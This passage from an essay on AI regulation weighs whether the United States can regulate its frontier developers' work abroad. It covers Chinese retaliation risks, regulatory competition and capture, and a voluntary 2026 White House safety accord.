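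Other governments can also copy a broad claim of authority. In October 2025, China announced that some goods made abroad would need a Chinese license if they contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover chips made abroad with American technology. It suspended the measure a month later during trade negotiations. An American law covering every affiliate's models could encourage China to demand reports about Chinese companies' laboratories in California.

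The cost of extra reports seems small for companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI. A long wait could do much more harm because it would not bind Chinese developers. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Amodei would use export controls to protect that lead. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower development, and so expects the United States to need an agreement with China.

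In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) are pessimistic about common rules. They argue that governments compete through regulation and that companies exploit this, sometimes by capturing the regulators. Governments must then choose between letting companies escape to weaker regimes and splitting the world into incompatible regimes. Groups of countries with similar interests may harmonize their rules, but the stakes are high enough to push countries toward isolation. If this is right, neither the United States nor the EU can expect to impose its AI rules worldwide.

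Advocates of company-based rules can answer that regulating five to ten American companies does not require worldwide authority, because their headquarters, executives and most valuable assets are easy to find. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). But the accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes part of its message as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Companies that are easy to convene can also lobby effectively, leading to the kind of capture Lancieri and co-authors describe.

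The small number of companies is still a strong reason to think the United States could regulate its own developers' work abroad. The United States has authority over the parent companies and can punish them without Malaysia's help. Lancieri and co-authors' argument is stronger for developers based elsewhere. A French or Chinese company with no American parent would fall outside the sample clause, and the United States could influence it only through sales, chips or an agreement with its government. As more countries have frontier developers of their own, any one country can achieve less by regulating its own companies.
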